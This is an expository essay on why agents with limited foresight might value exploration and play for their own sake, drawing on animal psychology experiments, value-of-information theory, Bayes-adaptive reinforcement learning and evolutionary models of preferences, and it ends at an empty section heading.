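# Curiosity, play and explicit planning in agents with limited foresight

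## What it means to want exploration and play for their own sake

Exploration is behaviour by which an animal, person or machine finds out about its surroundings. Often its purpose is plain, as when a hungry animal searches for food. But animals and people also explore and play when they have nothing obvious to gain, and psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have long tried to explain why. The explorer may have worked out that exploring will benefit it, or it may simply like to explore. Which motive serves it better depends a good deal on how far ahead it can think.

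Infant rats in an unfamiliar maze build a map of it in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, as they run up and down the corridors and sniff in the corners. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, an undated philosophical manuscript, uses these rats to show how widespread curious behaviour is among animals. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that food lies eight junctions into such a maze and a rat can predict only three junctions ahead.

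A rat in a maze might explore because it predicts that searching will lead to food and judges the food worth the effort. This is explicit planning, in which an agent (anything that chooses among actions) predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses by comparing how well those consequences serve its goals. Exploring would then have instrumental value for the rat, meaning that the rat values it only for what it leads to. But if the food lies beyond the last junction the rat can think about, planning gives it no reason to set off unless it already believes that searching mazes is generally worthwhile.

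A rat might explore a maze to find food, or it might like going down new corridors. In the second case, exploring has intrinsic value for the rat, meaning that the rat values it for its own sake. The rat also has a drive, which is a standing tendency to find an activity or outcome rewarding in itself, whether or not it is useful at the time. A rat with this drive can reach the food without thinking about food, and it will search an empty maze just as eagerly.

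### Three things called curiosity

In everyday use, "curiosity" can mean exploratory behaviour, the drive that produces it, or the considered judgement that knowledge is good in itself. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an online essay about artificial minds, draws nearly the same distinction. It mainly argues that even if an agent needs exploratory behaviour in order to learn, it does not follow that the agent will care about knowledge as an end.

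The behaviour can occur without the drive, as when a student reads a dull manual because the exam is on Friday. Some learning programs explore by taking a random action a small percentage of the time, which *Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) describes as the simple approach, and these programs have nothing like a liking for new things. Someone can also hold the judgement without the drive, sincerely thinking astronomy worth public money for its own sake but finding it boring to read about. A person can defend the judgement, or give it up on hearing a better argument, whereas a drive does not respond to argument in that way.

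Theorists disagree about whether curiosity involves some idea of knowledge. Philosophers have traditionally analysed it as a desire to know, and Nagel defends a version of that view for animals as well as people. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* argues against this view by comparing curiosity to hunger. Hunger serves to get nutrients into the body, but a hungry animal need not represent nutrients as its goal; it may just want to eat the thing in front of it. Likewise, curiosity serves to produce knowledge, but a rat pup may feel only an urge to investigate, and then find the learning rewarding. This seems the safer description of rats, since researchers still disagree about whether even monkeys can represent their own states of mind. The answer makes little difference to the comparison of drives with plans, because the animal finds learning rewarding on either account.

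### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from numerical feedback, offers more exact terms. At each step, the agent observes its situation, called the state, takes an action, and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the immediate result is. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The value function measures how good each state is in the long run, as the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy.

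Suppose the food is worth 10 to the rat, and each step from one junction to the next subtracts 1. The value of walking to the food is then 9 from one step away, 8 from two steps away, and 2 from the start, which is eight steps away, so the walk is worth making. But a rat that looks only three steps ahead from the start foresees three steps and no food, for a total of −3. Staying where it is has a value of 0, so it stays.

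If the rat also receives a bonus of 2 for each corridor it has not entered before, every new step is worth +1, and the rat sets off. After five steps the food is three steps away, which is within the rat's planning range, so it no longer needs the bonus. Counting only food and effort, the rat ends with 2 instead of 0. This total is the objective reward, the score a designer uses to evaluate the agent. In evolutionary models it is fitness, meaning expected reproductive success. The total that includes the bonus is the internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise. The example favours the exploration bonus because the rat walks straight to the food. A single wrong turning, one step in and one step back, would cancel the gain.

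In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues based their account in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* on the difference between the two rewards. They choose an internal reward by searching the possible reward functions for the one under which a learning agent achieves the highest expected fitness.

"Value" can be misleading here because reinforcement learning and philosophy use the word differently. In reinforcement learning, a junction near the food has a high value because of what it leads to, which philosophers would call instrumental value. Reward is the nearest thing to intrinsic value, but the match is loose. Philosophers who ask about intrinsic value usually have in mind an end, such as knowledge, and often want to know whether it deserves to be valued as well as whether somebody values it. Psychologists who speak of intrinsic motivation are describing why someone does an activity.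 In Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's definition, quoted by Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, the person does the activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". Oudeyer and colleagues warn that this distinction can become circular. The satisfaction of solving a puzzle is itself a consequence of solving it, so calling it inseparable already assumes that the motive is intrinsic.

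Internal reward is broader than either notion. It includes the reward for eating as well as the reward for novelty, and because it is only a number, it doesn't imply enjoyment or approval. The word "internal" also doesn't distinguish curiosity from hunger. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal and depend on conditions both inside and outside it. For example, a monkey's interest in a puzzle depends partly on the puzzle, and the reward it gets from food depends partly on how full it is.

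### What limits foresight

The rat in the maze is a bounded agent, meaning an agent with limited planning depth, knowledge, memory or computation. Planning depth is the number of steps ahead an agent considers when it chooses, which for this rat is three. A deeper planner can still choose badly if its beliefs are false or missing. A rat that believes the far corridors are empty will not go there, however far ahead it can plan. An agent may also have never thought of some possibilities. If a loose panel hides a second store of food and the rat has never considered that walls can open, it will not include the store in its calculations even as an unlikely outcome, and calculating faster would not change this.

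Planning also takes time. If every junction offers two paths, a rat has 8 routes to compare over three junctions and 256 over eight. An animal that could plan its whole route might therefore do better not to.

Learning makes up for some of this. When an agent finds a reward, it can raise its estimates for the steps that led there, and over many visits the higher estimates spread back to the start of the maze. But the rat must first find the food, and more than once. Nagel quotes a 2011 paper by Baldassarre on the biology of motivation, which argues that animals would never learn long chains of action if their only rewards were things like food, because animal learning fails when a long delay separates an action from its result. "Never" is probably too strong, since an animal can learn a chain backwards, one link at a time. But this is slow, and a short-lived animal may not have the time.

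### Hull, Harlow and Berlyne

The idea that animals explore by nature is old. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), in a history of theories of motivation, find it in the work of the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who in 1918 counted exploration as part of our "native equipment". But the leading theory a generation later, Clark Hull's, traced all behaviour to bodily needs. In this theory, lack of food or water produces a drive, the drive energises behaviour, and an animal tends to repeat whatever reduces the drive. A neutral thing that regularly accompanies such relief becomes rewarding too, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. In reinforcement learning terms, the relief is the reward and secondary reinforcement plays the role of the value function. On Hull's theory, a rat could come to like exploring only because exploring had led to food or relieved some other need.

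Comfortable, well-fed animals are often active and often learn, which was a problem for drive theory. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, saw two possible replies. A drive theorist could add further drives, for exploring, manipulating and so on, or could say that the animal had acquired these motives by association with existing drives. Hebb thought both replies had difficulties, but admitted that he could not decisively refute either.

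In 1950 Harry Harlow reported on rhesus monkeys given a mechanical puzzle that they could solve only by working six catches, clasps and levers in the right order. They got no food for it, but they kept at it until they could solve it with high accuracy, and their learning curve looked like that of animals motivated by hunger or thirst. Harlow concluded that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, and his paper seems to be the first to use the phrase "intrinsically motivated". Sidowski and Lindsley report in *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir of his career, that food, water and sex were neither sufficient nor necessary to start such behaviour.

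Two kinds of evidence persuaded most psychologists that the monkeys had not learned to like handling objects because it had earlier brought them food, as a defender of Hull could still argue. First, Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish translation of his 1966 *Science* article, argued that exploration appears too soon after birth to derive from hunger, thirst, sex or the fear of pain. Second, Singh and colleagues note that a learned reward, or secondary reinforcer, loses its power unless it is often paired with the primary one, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without such pairing.

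The evidence on fading is stronger than the evidence from newborns, because a newborn also feeds from its first day and some early association is hard to rule out. Interest in any particular place does wear off, however. Berlyne describes rats that explored a new enclosure less and less, resumed exploring after a time away, and did so more weakly with each day's return. The appetite for new things lasts, though each new thing satisfies it for a while. None of this counts against the usefulness of exploration, since the dispute was about whether each animal learns in its own lifetime that exploring is useful or is born with the motive to explore.

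Besides arguing against Hull, Berlyne studied what attracts exploration, and found that novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity mattered more than brightness or loudness. In one experiment he showed people ten pairs of animal drawings for ten seconds each. One drawing was the same in every pair and the other was always new, and people spent less and less time looking at the repeated one. He also distinguished specific exploration from diversive exploration. In specific exploration, an animal is troubled by a gap in its information and seeks exactly what would fill it. In diversive exploration, it has too little stimulation and looks for almost any kind. Berlyne used "curiosity" only for the discomfort behind specific exploration.

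Berlyne's curiosity resembles one of Hull's drives in that it is an unpleasant state that information relieves. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration in general does not work like this, because it does not start with a bodily disturbance or end when the body returns to balance. "Drive" can also mean, more broadly, a standing tendency to find something rewarding. A drive in this sense requires no deficit, so it covers both the urge to settle a question and the pleasure of looking around.

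### How to tell a drive from a plan

Watching a monkey work on a puzzle doesn't show whether it expects to gain something by it. An observer can test this by making the behaviour visibly useless or disadvantageous and seeing whether it persists. An explicit planner stops when it can see that exploring will bring nothing it wants, while an agent with a drive to explore continues, at least for a while.

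The cleanest experiment of this kind, described by Oudeyer and colleagues, was run by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka in 2009. On each trial, a monkey had an even chance of a large or a small reward. Before the reward came, the monkey chose between two targets. One turned into a pattern that reliably indicated which reward was coming, and the other turned into a pattern that gave no information. The choice didn't affect the reward, but the monkeys still came to prefer the informative target consistently. In a later study, monkeys chose information even when it meant slightly less juice.

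People do something similar. In an experiment that Nagel recounts, Hsee and Ruan left participants in a room with thirty trick pens. Ten had a red sticker and always gave a painful shock when clicked, ten had a green sticker and never did, and ten had a yellow sticker and might do either. The participants knew all this. They clicked more yellow pens than red and green together, though they could have relieved boredom just as easily with pens whose effect they knew.

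Enduring harm to explore is, by itself, weaker evidence that an animal wants exploration for its own sake than exploring something useless. Nagel cites work from 1931 in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed an electrified floor to reach new ground. This shows how strongly the rats wanted to get there, but a planner would also accept a shock if it expected the new ground to hold enough food for later. Another test is to change the animal's needs. Octopuses touch clams more when they are hungry, but explore plastic toys equally whether they are hungry or full, which suggests that they are not examining the toys as possible meals.

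The test requires the agent to have grasped that the behaviour is useless. Otherwise, the experimenter may mistake a planner with false beliefs for an agent with a drive. An animal may also keep seeking information out of habit, because information has nearly always been useful to it. The monkeys' preference for the informative target developed as they gained experience of the task. This is some evidence against a habit carried over from elsewhere, which one would expect to be present at the start and then weaken. Stopping is harder to interpret than persisting, because a drive competes with other motives. A rat that turns back at a stronger shock may want to explore as much as before but want even more to avoid being hurt.

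## How explicit planning values information, and where short foresight makes it fail

An explicit planner can explore without valuing exploration for its own sake, if it can calculate what information is worth. Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. The agent can open only one box, which costs 6, but it can first buy up to two clues for 1 each. Each clue halves the number of boxes that could hold the prize. Without clues, the expected result of opening a box is 2.5 − 6 = −3.5, so the agent does better to walk away with 0. With both clues, it knows where the prize is and can open that box for a gain of 10 − 6 = 4, or 2 after paying for the clues.

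The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it, not counting the cost of observing. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, trace the idea in decision analysis to work by Howard in 1966. If an observation can have the results e₁, e₂ and so on, its value is

VOI = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) − maxₐ EU(a)

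where EU(a) is the expected utility of act a, meaning the worth of its possible outcomes averaged by their probabilities. To use the formula, the agent finds the best act for each possible result, averages the expected utilities of those acts according to how likely each result is, and subtracts the expected utility of the best act it could choose now. The two clues together are worth 4 − 0 = 4, and the agent pays 2 for them.

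### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, for an ideal agent, this number is never negative. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. An agent that chooses now must pick one act to cover every possible result, while an agent that waits can pick a different act for each result, or the same act every time. Waiting is therefore at least as good in expectation, and strictly better if there is any chance that the result will change the choice. Ramsey had already proved a version of this in a note from the 1920s, published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

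The proof assumes that the observation is free and that making it does not alter anything that matters to the outcome. Skyrms illustrates the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best act. Someone who expects to misread the evidence, or to read it correctly but choose badly, may have good reason not to look. The online essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" before examining what the proof presupposes.

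The theorem also depends on the theory of choice. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news would be that one had done it, and Skyrms describes a case where an agent that follows it refuses a free look. An experimenter who predicts people's choices fairly well has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take a visible thousand dollars as well. She offers a peek inside and warns that her predictions are just as good for people who peek. The agent declines because it foresees that it would take everything whatever it saw, which would be a sign that the closed box is empty. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the theorem also does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as those who give an event a range of probabilities, under the plausible existing rules for how such agents should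 decide.

None of these problems arise with the four boxes, because a clue does not move the prize. But Good's theorem guarantees only that a free clue does no harm. When each clue costs 1, the agent has to know how much it is worth.

### Planning over future beliefs

To value a clue correctly, an agent must consider everything it could do afterwards, including buying another clue. It can do this by treating what it knows as part of its situation and reasoning backwards from the end. In the box game, the only relevant knowledge is how many boxes could still hold the prize.

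| Boxes left | Open one | Walk away | Buy a clue | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 | none left | 4 |
| 2 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 0 | −1 + 4 = 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 − 6 = −3.5 | 0 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 2 |

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the general form of this method a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual formal model of states, actions and rewards. In the version that Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, define, the agent does not know which of several such processes it is in. Its full state, or hyperstate, therefore has two parts: its physical situation s, and the probabilities p that it gives to the candidate worlds. The value of an action a is then

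Q(s, p, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, p, a) · V(s′, p′)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is a situation that might come next, p′ is what the agent would believe after seeing s′, and V is the value of the best plan from there on. The sum runs over every possible s′.

This equation doesn't reward exploration for its own sake. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that an agent that takes the best action in the enlarged problem acts optimally given its beliefs, so it doesn't have to decide separately between exploring and using what it knows. It gathers information when it expects better choices later to gain more reward than it gives up now. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that bears on future returns.

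The simplest problems of this kind are bandits, named after slot machines. The agent faces several levers with unknown payoffs and pulls one at a time. In the 1970s John Gittins showed that the agent can give each lever a score, now called the Gittins index, and always pull the lever with the highest score. A lever's index is the fixed payoff per pull that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the lever first, with the freedom to switch to the fixed payoff later.

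Suppose an untried lever gives a reward of either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. An agent that cares only about the next pull values the lever at 0.5. If the agent weights the reward from each pull at 90 per cent of the one before, the lever's index is about 0.91, so the agent would rather try it than take a guaranteed 0.9 per pull. This is because the agent can switch after one pull if the lever is bad and keep pulling it if it is good. The method takes little computation because the agent can work out each index from that lever alone. It requires that the levers be independent, that a lever not change while nobody pulls it, and that the agent discount the future at a constant rate.

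### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

Arumugam and Singh credit Duff and Barto (1997) with identifying bandits as a unique setting in which Gittins indices make the optimal solution computationally tractable. Most other problems have far too many hyperstates, because different experiences leave the agent with different beliefs. In *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search*, Dimitrakakis (2009) represents possible futures as a tree that branches at every action and observation, and which is infinitely large in most problems of interest. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), the exact solution remains infeasible even with very few physical states, since there may still be unlimited possible beliefs and the agent must average over all of them at each step.

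Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon as the number of steps an agent needs, in the worst case, to learn everything there is to learn about which world it is in. After that, only ordinary planning remains. If every possible first action would reveal which world the agent is in, the problem is fairly easy even with a thousand steps left.

Krause and Guestrin studied the related problem of choosing which observations to make on a limited budget. They can find the best plan efficiently when the unknown quantities form a chain, with each depending directly only on its neighbours. Their model of hourly readings from one temperature sensor has this structure. For a fixed budget, the work grows roughly as the cube of the number of readings. But with two correlated sensors, selecting the best readings is among the hardest problems in the class NP^PP. Solving such a problem is like finding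 a choice that succeeds in most circumstances, when even checking one choice means counting the circumstances in which it works.

Krause and Guestrin also proved that even calculating the value of information can be intractable. Their example is a naive Bayes model, such as one in which an illness produces several symptoms independently. The calculation is as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, and no efficient method can approximate it within any fixed factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These are all worst-case results, so they rule out a fast procedure that always works, under the usual assumptions, but do not show that any particular animal or machine faces a hard case.

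### A planner that looks one clue ahead

Many programs avoid the difficulty by considering one observation at a time. They estimate how much an observation would improve the final choice if they had to act immediately afterwards, and make the observation if that improvement is worth more than the resources it would use. This approach, which researchers call greedy or myopic, has no performance guarantee in general.

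One-step planning fails in the box game. A single clue leaves two boxes, and opening either has an expected result of −1, so the agent would still walk away. A one-step planner therefore values the clue at 0 and doesn't buy it, because it costs 1. A two-step planner buys both clues, opens the right box and nets 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. The one-step planner correctly predicts what it would do with a single clue if it could buy no more, but it wrongly assumes that it would have to decide whether to open a box straight afterwards.

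If the one-step planner gets a bonus of 1.2 for each new clue, it values the first clue at 0 − 1 + 1.2 = 0.2 and buys it. With two boxes left, another clue would show which box is right. That clue is worth 4 even to a one-step planner, so the agent buys it too, as it would have done without the bonus. It then opens the right box. Its objective reward is 2, the same as the two-step planner's, although its internal reward is 4.4 because it includes the two bonuses. Any bonus above 1 would have had the same effect, but a bonus of 0.9 would have been too small to change the agent's choice. The bonus made up for the rat's inability to foresee distant food in the maze, and here it makes up for the agent's inability to foresee how it will use the first clue.

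Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a more general result of this kind in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends it. Suppose an agent can buy any amount of information. Under certain conditions, the first small amount has no marginal value, so a graph of value against quantity starts out flat. If any amount of information has value, the graph must get steeper somewhere, so returns increase over some range. A buyer who pays a fixed price per unit will therefore buy either a substantial amount or none.

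The conditions require that, as the amount of information rises from zero, the probabilities of the different signals change smoothly and the agent's best act moves smoothly away from the one it would have chosen uninformed. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives a simpler explanation for cases where only finitely many acts are worth considering. Each act is best over a whole region of possible beliefs, and information that leaves the agent inside the region cannot change what it does. In the box game, opening a box is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 60 per cent sure that the prize is there, and one clue makes it only 50 per cent sure. The clue is worthless for the same reason, although it is too large a piece of information for the theorem about small amounts to strictly apply.

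Chade and Schlee also give cases where the theorem's conditions fail and a little information is valuable from the start. An agent indifferent between two acts can benefit from even a very weak hint. An agent can also benefit from a weak source of information if it has a small chance of revealing the truth outright. Suppose a ticket has an even chance of naming the right box and is otherwise blank. On average it carries as much information as one clue, which is one bit, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. But the ticket is worth half of 4, or 2, so at a price of 1 even the one-step planner buys it. A ticket with one chance in a hundred of naming the box would still be worth 0.04.

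Whitmeyer proves that the first small amount of information does have positive value if we measure quantity by the expected change in the agent's beliefs, as bits do, and the agent always gets the most useful information of a given quantity. So a short-sighted planner does badly when useful knowledge arrives in pieces that are useless separately, but it can do well when a single observation may settle the choice.

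Krause and Guestrin's experiments suggest that the loss from greedy choice is often modest. In one, they chose which of 24 hourly temperature readings to take in a building. When they could take fewer than about half, the optimal methods reduced uncertainty by several per cent more than the greedy method. With a large number of readings, the greedy method picked almost the same ones as the best fixed selection. The gap was wider when they located the boundaries of certain regions in DNA. With six observations, the optimal plan's classification error was 25 per cent lower than the greedy method's. But these tests scored observations by how much they sharpened the estimates, so even a first reading usually had some value, whereas a first clue in the box game has none until it changes the decision.

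### Unforeseen possibilities and the cost of thinking

One more step of foresight solves the box game, but no amount of foresight helps with possibilities the agent has never thought of, like the food behind the loose panel in the rat's maze. The agent calculates no value for a clue about such a possibility. Arumugam and Singh rule out these cases by assuming that the true world is among the finite set of worlds the agent already considers.

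Good's theorem does not fill this gap either. Skyrms shows that it holds even for an agent that cannot list in advance the observations it might make, as long as the agent regards its coming change in belief as genuine learning. But his proof still assumes a fixed set of possible states of the world for the agent to have beliefs about. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online essay about superintelligent machines, proposes that an agent might make a rough allowance for what it has missed, because odd things have turned out to matter before.

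Thinking can also do an agent more harm than good. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for beliefs that change through thought alone, and Skyrms's version of the theorem covers these as well. Thinking, like gathering evidence, never lowers expected utility if it uses no time or other resources. But real thinking takes time, and the opportunity may be gone before the agent finishes. Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent treat each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the loss from delay. Reasoning about how much to reason is called metareasoning. If working out the two-clue plan would lose an agent more than 2, it should leave the boxes without doing the calculation.

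But the agent can hardly know this in advance, and calculating the exact value of a computation may be harder than the original problem. Russell and Wefald therefore valued computations one at a time, as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. A planner that does this can stop thinking too early, for the same reason that the one-step planner stops buying clues. One more step of thought may not change the decision, even when two would. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) similarly treats choosing which branches of a tree of future beliefs to examine as an exploration problem nested inside the original one, and adapts bandit methods to solve it.

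### What a short-sighted planner can do

The most direct remedy is to search deeper. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes a method that repeatedly draws one possible world from the agent's current beliefs, simulates a course of action in it, and averages the results, which avoids examining every branch. With infinitely many samples, the method converges on the optimal policy. An agent with limited time gets an approximation, and even that requires a good model of the possible worlds. Each further step of search also multiplies the work, as it did for the rat comparing routes.

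Learned value estimates can replace some of this search. If the one-step planner knew that having two boxes left is worth 3, it would value the first clue at −1 + 3 = 2 and buy it without looking further ahead. It could learn this from games that start with one clue given, because in those it buys the other clue and nets 3. If every game starts with four boxes, it never buys a clue and never learns this value. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to explore a new one. The trained agent can come close to the optimal policy without planning over beliefs each time. This requires a large supply of similar tasks, and something other than the agent's own short-sighted planning to make it explore them during training.

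Rules of thumb take even less computation, but they work only in suitable environments. One common rule, which *Better Optimism By Bayes* describes, is to draw a possible world at random from one's beliefs and plan as if it were the real one. This works well with bandits, since an uncertain lever will sometimes look best in the drawn world, and the agent will then try it. In the box game it is worse than doing nothing. The agent supposes that the prize is in, say, the third box, sees no use for clues, and opens that box, for an average result of −3.5. A rule of collecting clues that lose few points before taking any step that could lose many would earn the full 2, but an agent needs some reason to think that such clues will be useful in combination in its environment.

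An agent can also choose observations by how much uncertainty they remove, without considering which decisions they will improve. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives a method for selecting observations that comes provably close to the best possible information gain, which plain greedy methods had not guaranteed. Each clue in the box game removes exactly one bit of uncertainty, so an agent that valued every bit at 1.2 would buy both clues, just as it did with the bonus. Some exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning work similarly and shrink as the agent's beliefs become firmer. All of these methods depend on a designer or natural selection having already picked out uncertainty worth removing, because the agent no longer checks whether removing it would improve a decision.

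## Why evolution gave animals goals other than offspring

Natural selection favours a behaviour only if it helps animals leave descendants. Economists who study the origin of preferences have therefore asked why animals want food, sex or new places for their own sake. An animal could instead care only about offspring, and eat, mate or explore whenever it worked out that this would produce more.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue in *Information, evolution and utility* that pursuing only offspring would take knowledge that no animal is born with. People who cared only about descendants would need to know that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, and that the chance varies with the partner's age and health. Mutations can strengthen a sexual urge far more easily than they can build in facts like these.

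### A choice with misread odds

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent chooses once whether to accept an option, such as eating something it has found. It succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The true advantage of accepting is therefore Δ = p − q. Both probabilities vary from one situation to another, and the agent sees only a noisy signal of each. It must use the same rule to convert both signals into estimates, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other. The difference between the two estimates is δ, the estimated advantage.

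The agent gets a utility of 1 from success, 0 from failure, and y from the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore accepts if

y + δ > 0

An agent with y = 0 cares only about success. If y is positive, the act has intrinsic value for the agent.

Suppose an animal comes across an unfamiliar thicket, and "accepting" means going in to investigate. Investigating would raise its chance of surviving to breed by 0.06, but the animal estimates the change at −0.04. With y = 0, it walks past. With y = 0.08, the estimate plus y is +0.04, so it goes in and gains the 0.06. At a second thicket, the true change and the estimate are both −0.05. With y still at 0.08, the total is +0.03, so the animal goes in and loses 0.05.

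If the two kinds of thicket are equally common, a y of 0.08 still benefits the animal by an average of 0.005 per thicket. It does harm if fewer than five in eleven thickets are of the first kind. A y between 0.04 and 0.05 would be better, because the animal would then choose correctly at both. But if the animal had also estimated −0.04 at the second thicket, no value of y could have made it choose correctly at both.

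Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

This means that when the agent is exactly undecided, accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average. An agent that interprets its signals correctly meets this condition at y = 0. Raising y to 0.08 would only make it accept options that it correctly rates between −0.08 and 0. So an agent that fully understands the world does strictly better if it cares only about descendants. Noise alone does not change this, because an agent that allows for it properly still makes mistakes, but a fixed liking would not reduce them.

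An agent that misreads its signals generally does better if the act itself carries some utility, positive or negative. But if its errors happen to cancel out at the point where it is undecided, it does best with no utility attached to the act. Samuelson and Swinkels show that such cases are rare. They also assume that, on average, the act's true advantage never falls as the agent's estimate of it rises.

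### What a liking corrects

In this model, an act's utility makes up for the part of its value that the agent fails to see. Courtship, for example, needs no utility of its own if an animal likes sex and knows what behaviour leads to it. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest in a footnote that moths are drawn to light because they cannot assess the benefit of meeting other moths there. They present no evidence for this, so the example only illustrates the idea.

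The best utility depends on the animal's error in close decisions, not on its average error. Suppose that when the animal estimates an option's advantage as δ, the true advantage is 0.05 + 0.5δ on average. The best y is then 0.1, because the true advantage averages 0 when the estimate is −0.1. If the animal's estimates are usually around 0.4, it usually overrates the option, whose true advantage is then about 0.25. The animal still benefits from a push towards accepting, because the push changes only decisions where the estimate is between −0.1 and 0, and in that range the animal underrates the option.

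The push should be larger when the estimates are less informative about the truth. If the true advantage were 0.05 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 0.5. Samuelson and Swinkels think this may be why people can't go without blinking for more than a few seconds. People hardly ever have reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea.

Selection could also improve an animal's beliefs, but Samuelson and Swinkels show that even the best single rule for reading signals leaves errors that a liking can correct. A liking is also easier to evolve than knowledge. If animals that like carrots slightly more leave more descendants, the taste can spread in small steps, however complicated the effects of vitamin A on the body. Building in knowledge of those effects would take far more trial and error, and an individual can't learn quickly enough which nutrients lead to healthy births. Samuelson and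 Swinkels admit that a single rule for all signals is unrealistic, but their argument only requires that animals have fewer ways of processing information than kinds of situation to deal with.

### Combining ancestral and local information

An individual also knows things that selection could not have built in, such as where the prey is today. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask how inherited preferences can combine this local knowledge with ancestral experience. They model selection among heritable preferences over many generations as a designer, Nature. Nature observes the lasting features of the environment, s, and chooses a utility function for an individual that will later observe the local conditions, t.

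They prove that, under certain conditions, an individual makes the best choice possible with both kinds of information if it maximises the expected value of

utility = fitness + α(x, s)

Here x is the action, and α is a term that depends on x and on ancestral experience. The individual doesn't have to know s. It finds some actions more or less attractive than its own estimate of their effect on fitness would justify.

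Rayo and Robson work out a case in which fitness falls with the square of the distance between the action and an unknown ideal. Suppose the action is the number of hours, x, that an animal spends exploring each day. Ancestral experience points to 4 hours and local signs point to 2. If both sources are equally precise, the best choice is 3 hours, which the animal will choose if its utility is fitness minus (x − 4)². If ancestral experience is three times as precise, the best choice is 3.5 hours and the penalty should be 3(x − 4)². An animal with perfect local information needs no penalty and can maximise fitness directly.

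Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall because a hiker meets so many of them, but hikers worry more about polar bears. Hikers seldom have a good reason to approach a bear, so an inherited fear can safely override their own judgement. They often have good reasons to cross a river, so their judgement should count for more there.

This result is stronger than Samuelson and Swinkels's, in which the agent still makes avoidable mistakes after its utility has been adjusted. It also requires more of the individual, which must draw correct conclusions from its local information. Rayo and Robson point out that one can rewrite the utility in terms of actions and the state of the world alone. An animal would then need no idea of fitness or offspring, though the original formula seems to require one. It would still have to predict how its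 actions would turn out.

In a later working-paper version, revised in 2014, Rayo and Robson (2013) argue that how strongly an animal wants a thing depends on how ignorant the animal is of the thing's importance to fitness. They reject the common view that animals should want a thing in proportion to its contribution to fitness. An outcome could matter greatly and still need little extra utility if the animal already understood how it contributed to fitness.

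### Too few offspring to learn from

An animal might try to learn from experience which behaviour produces offspring, but it has very few offspring to learn from. Samuelson and Swinkels credit this argument to Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, a survey by Robson and Robalino (2025), gives a numerical example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An individual tries each option once, then commits to the one that produced more offspring, tossing a coin if they tied.

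The individual commits to the worse option a third of the time, so its expected number of offspring after committing is about 1.56, compared with 1.67 for an individual born with a preference for A. If the two types started out in equal numbers, that difference alone would make the type born with the preference about twice as numerous as the other after ten generations.

The inherited preference is an advantage only if A remains the better option for many generations. Robson's 2001 paper is about the bandits described earlier, where the better option is not known in advance. He shows that individuals can adapt to any such problem if their utility comes from the rate at which outcomes produce expected offspring and they follow a simple rule of thumb that doesn't require beliefs about probabilities.

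Robson and Robalino apply a similar division of labour to foraging, where an animal chooses which foods to look for and where. The effect of a mixed diet on reproduction stays the same for long periods, so selection can build it into the animal's tastes. The places where each food is plentiful change too quickly for selection to do the same, but the animal can learn them. It may eat thousands of meals and raise only a few young, so an animal that values food gets feedback much sooner than one that values only offspring.

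### Wanting what is in view

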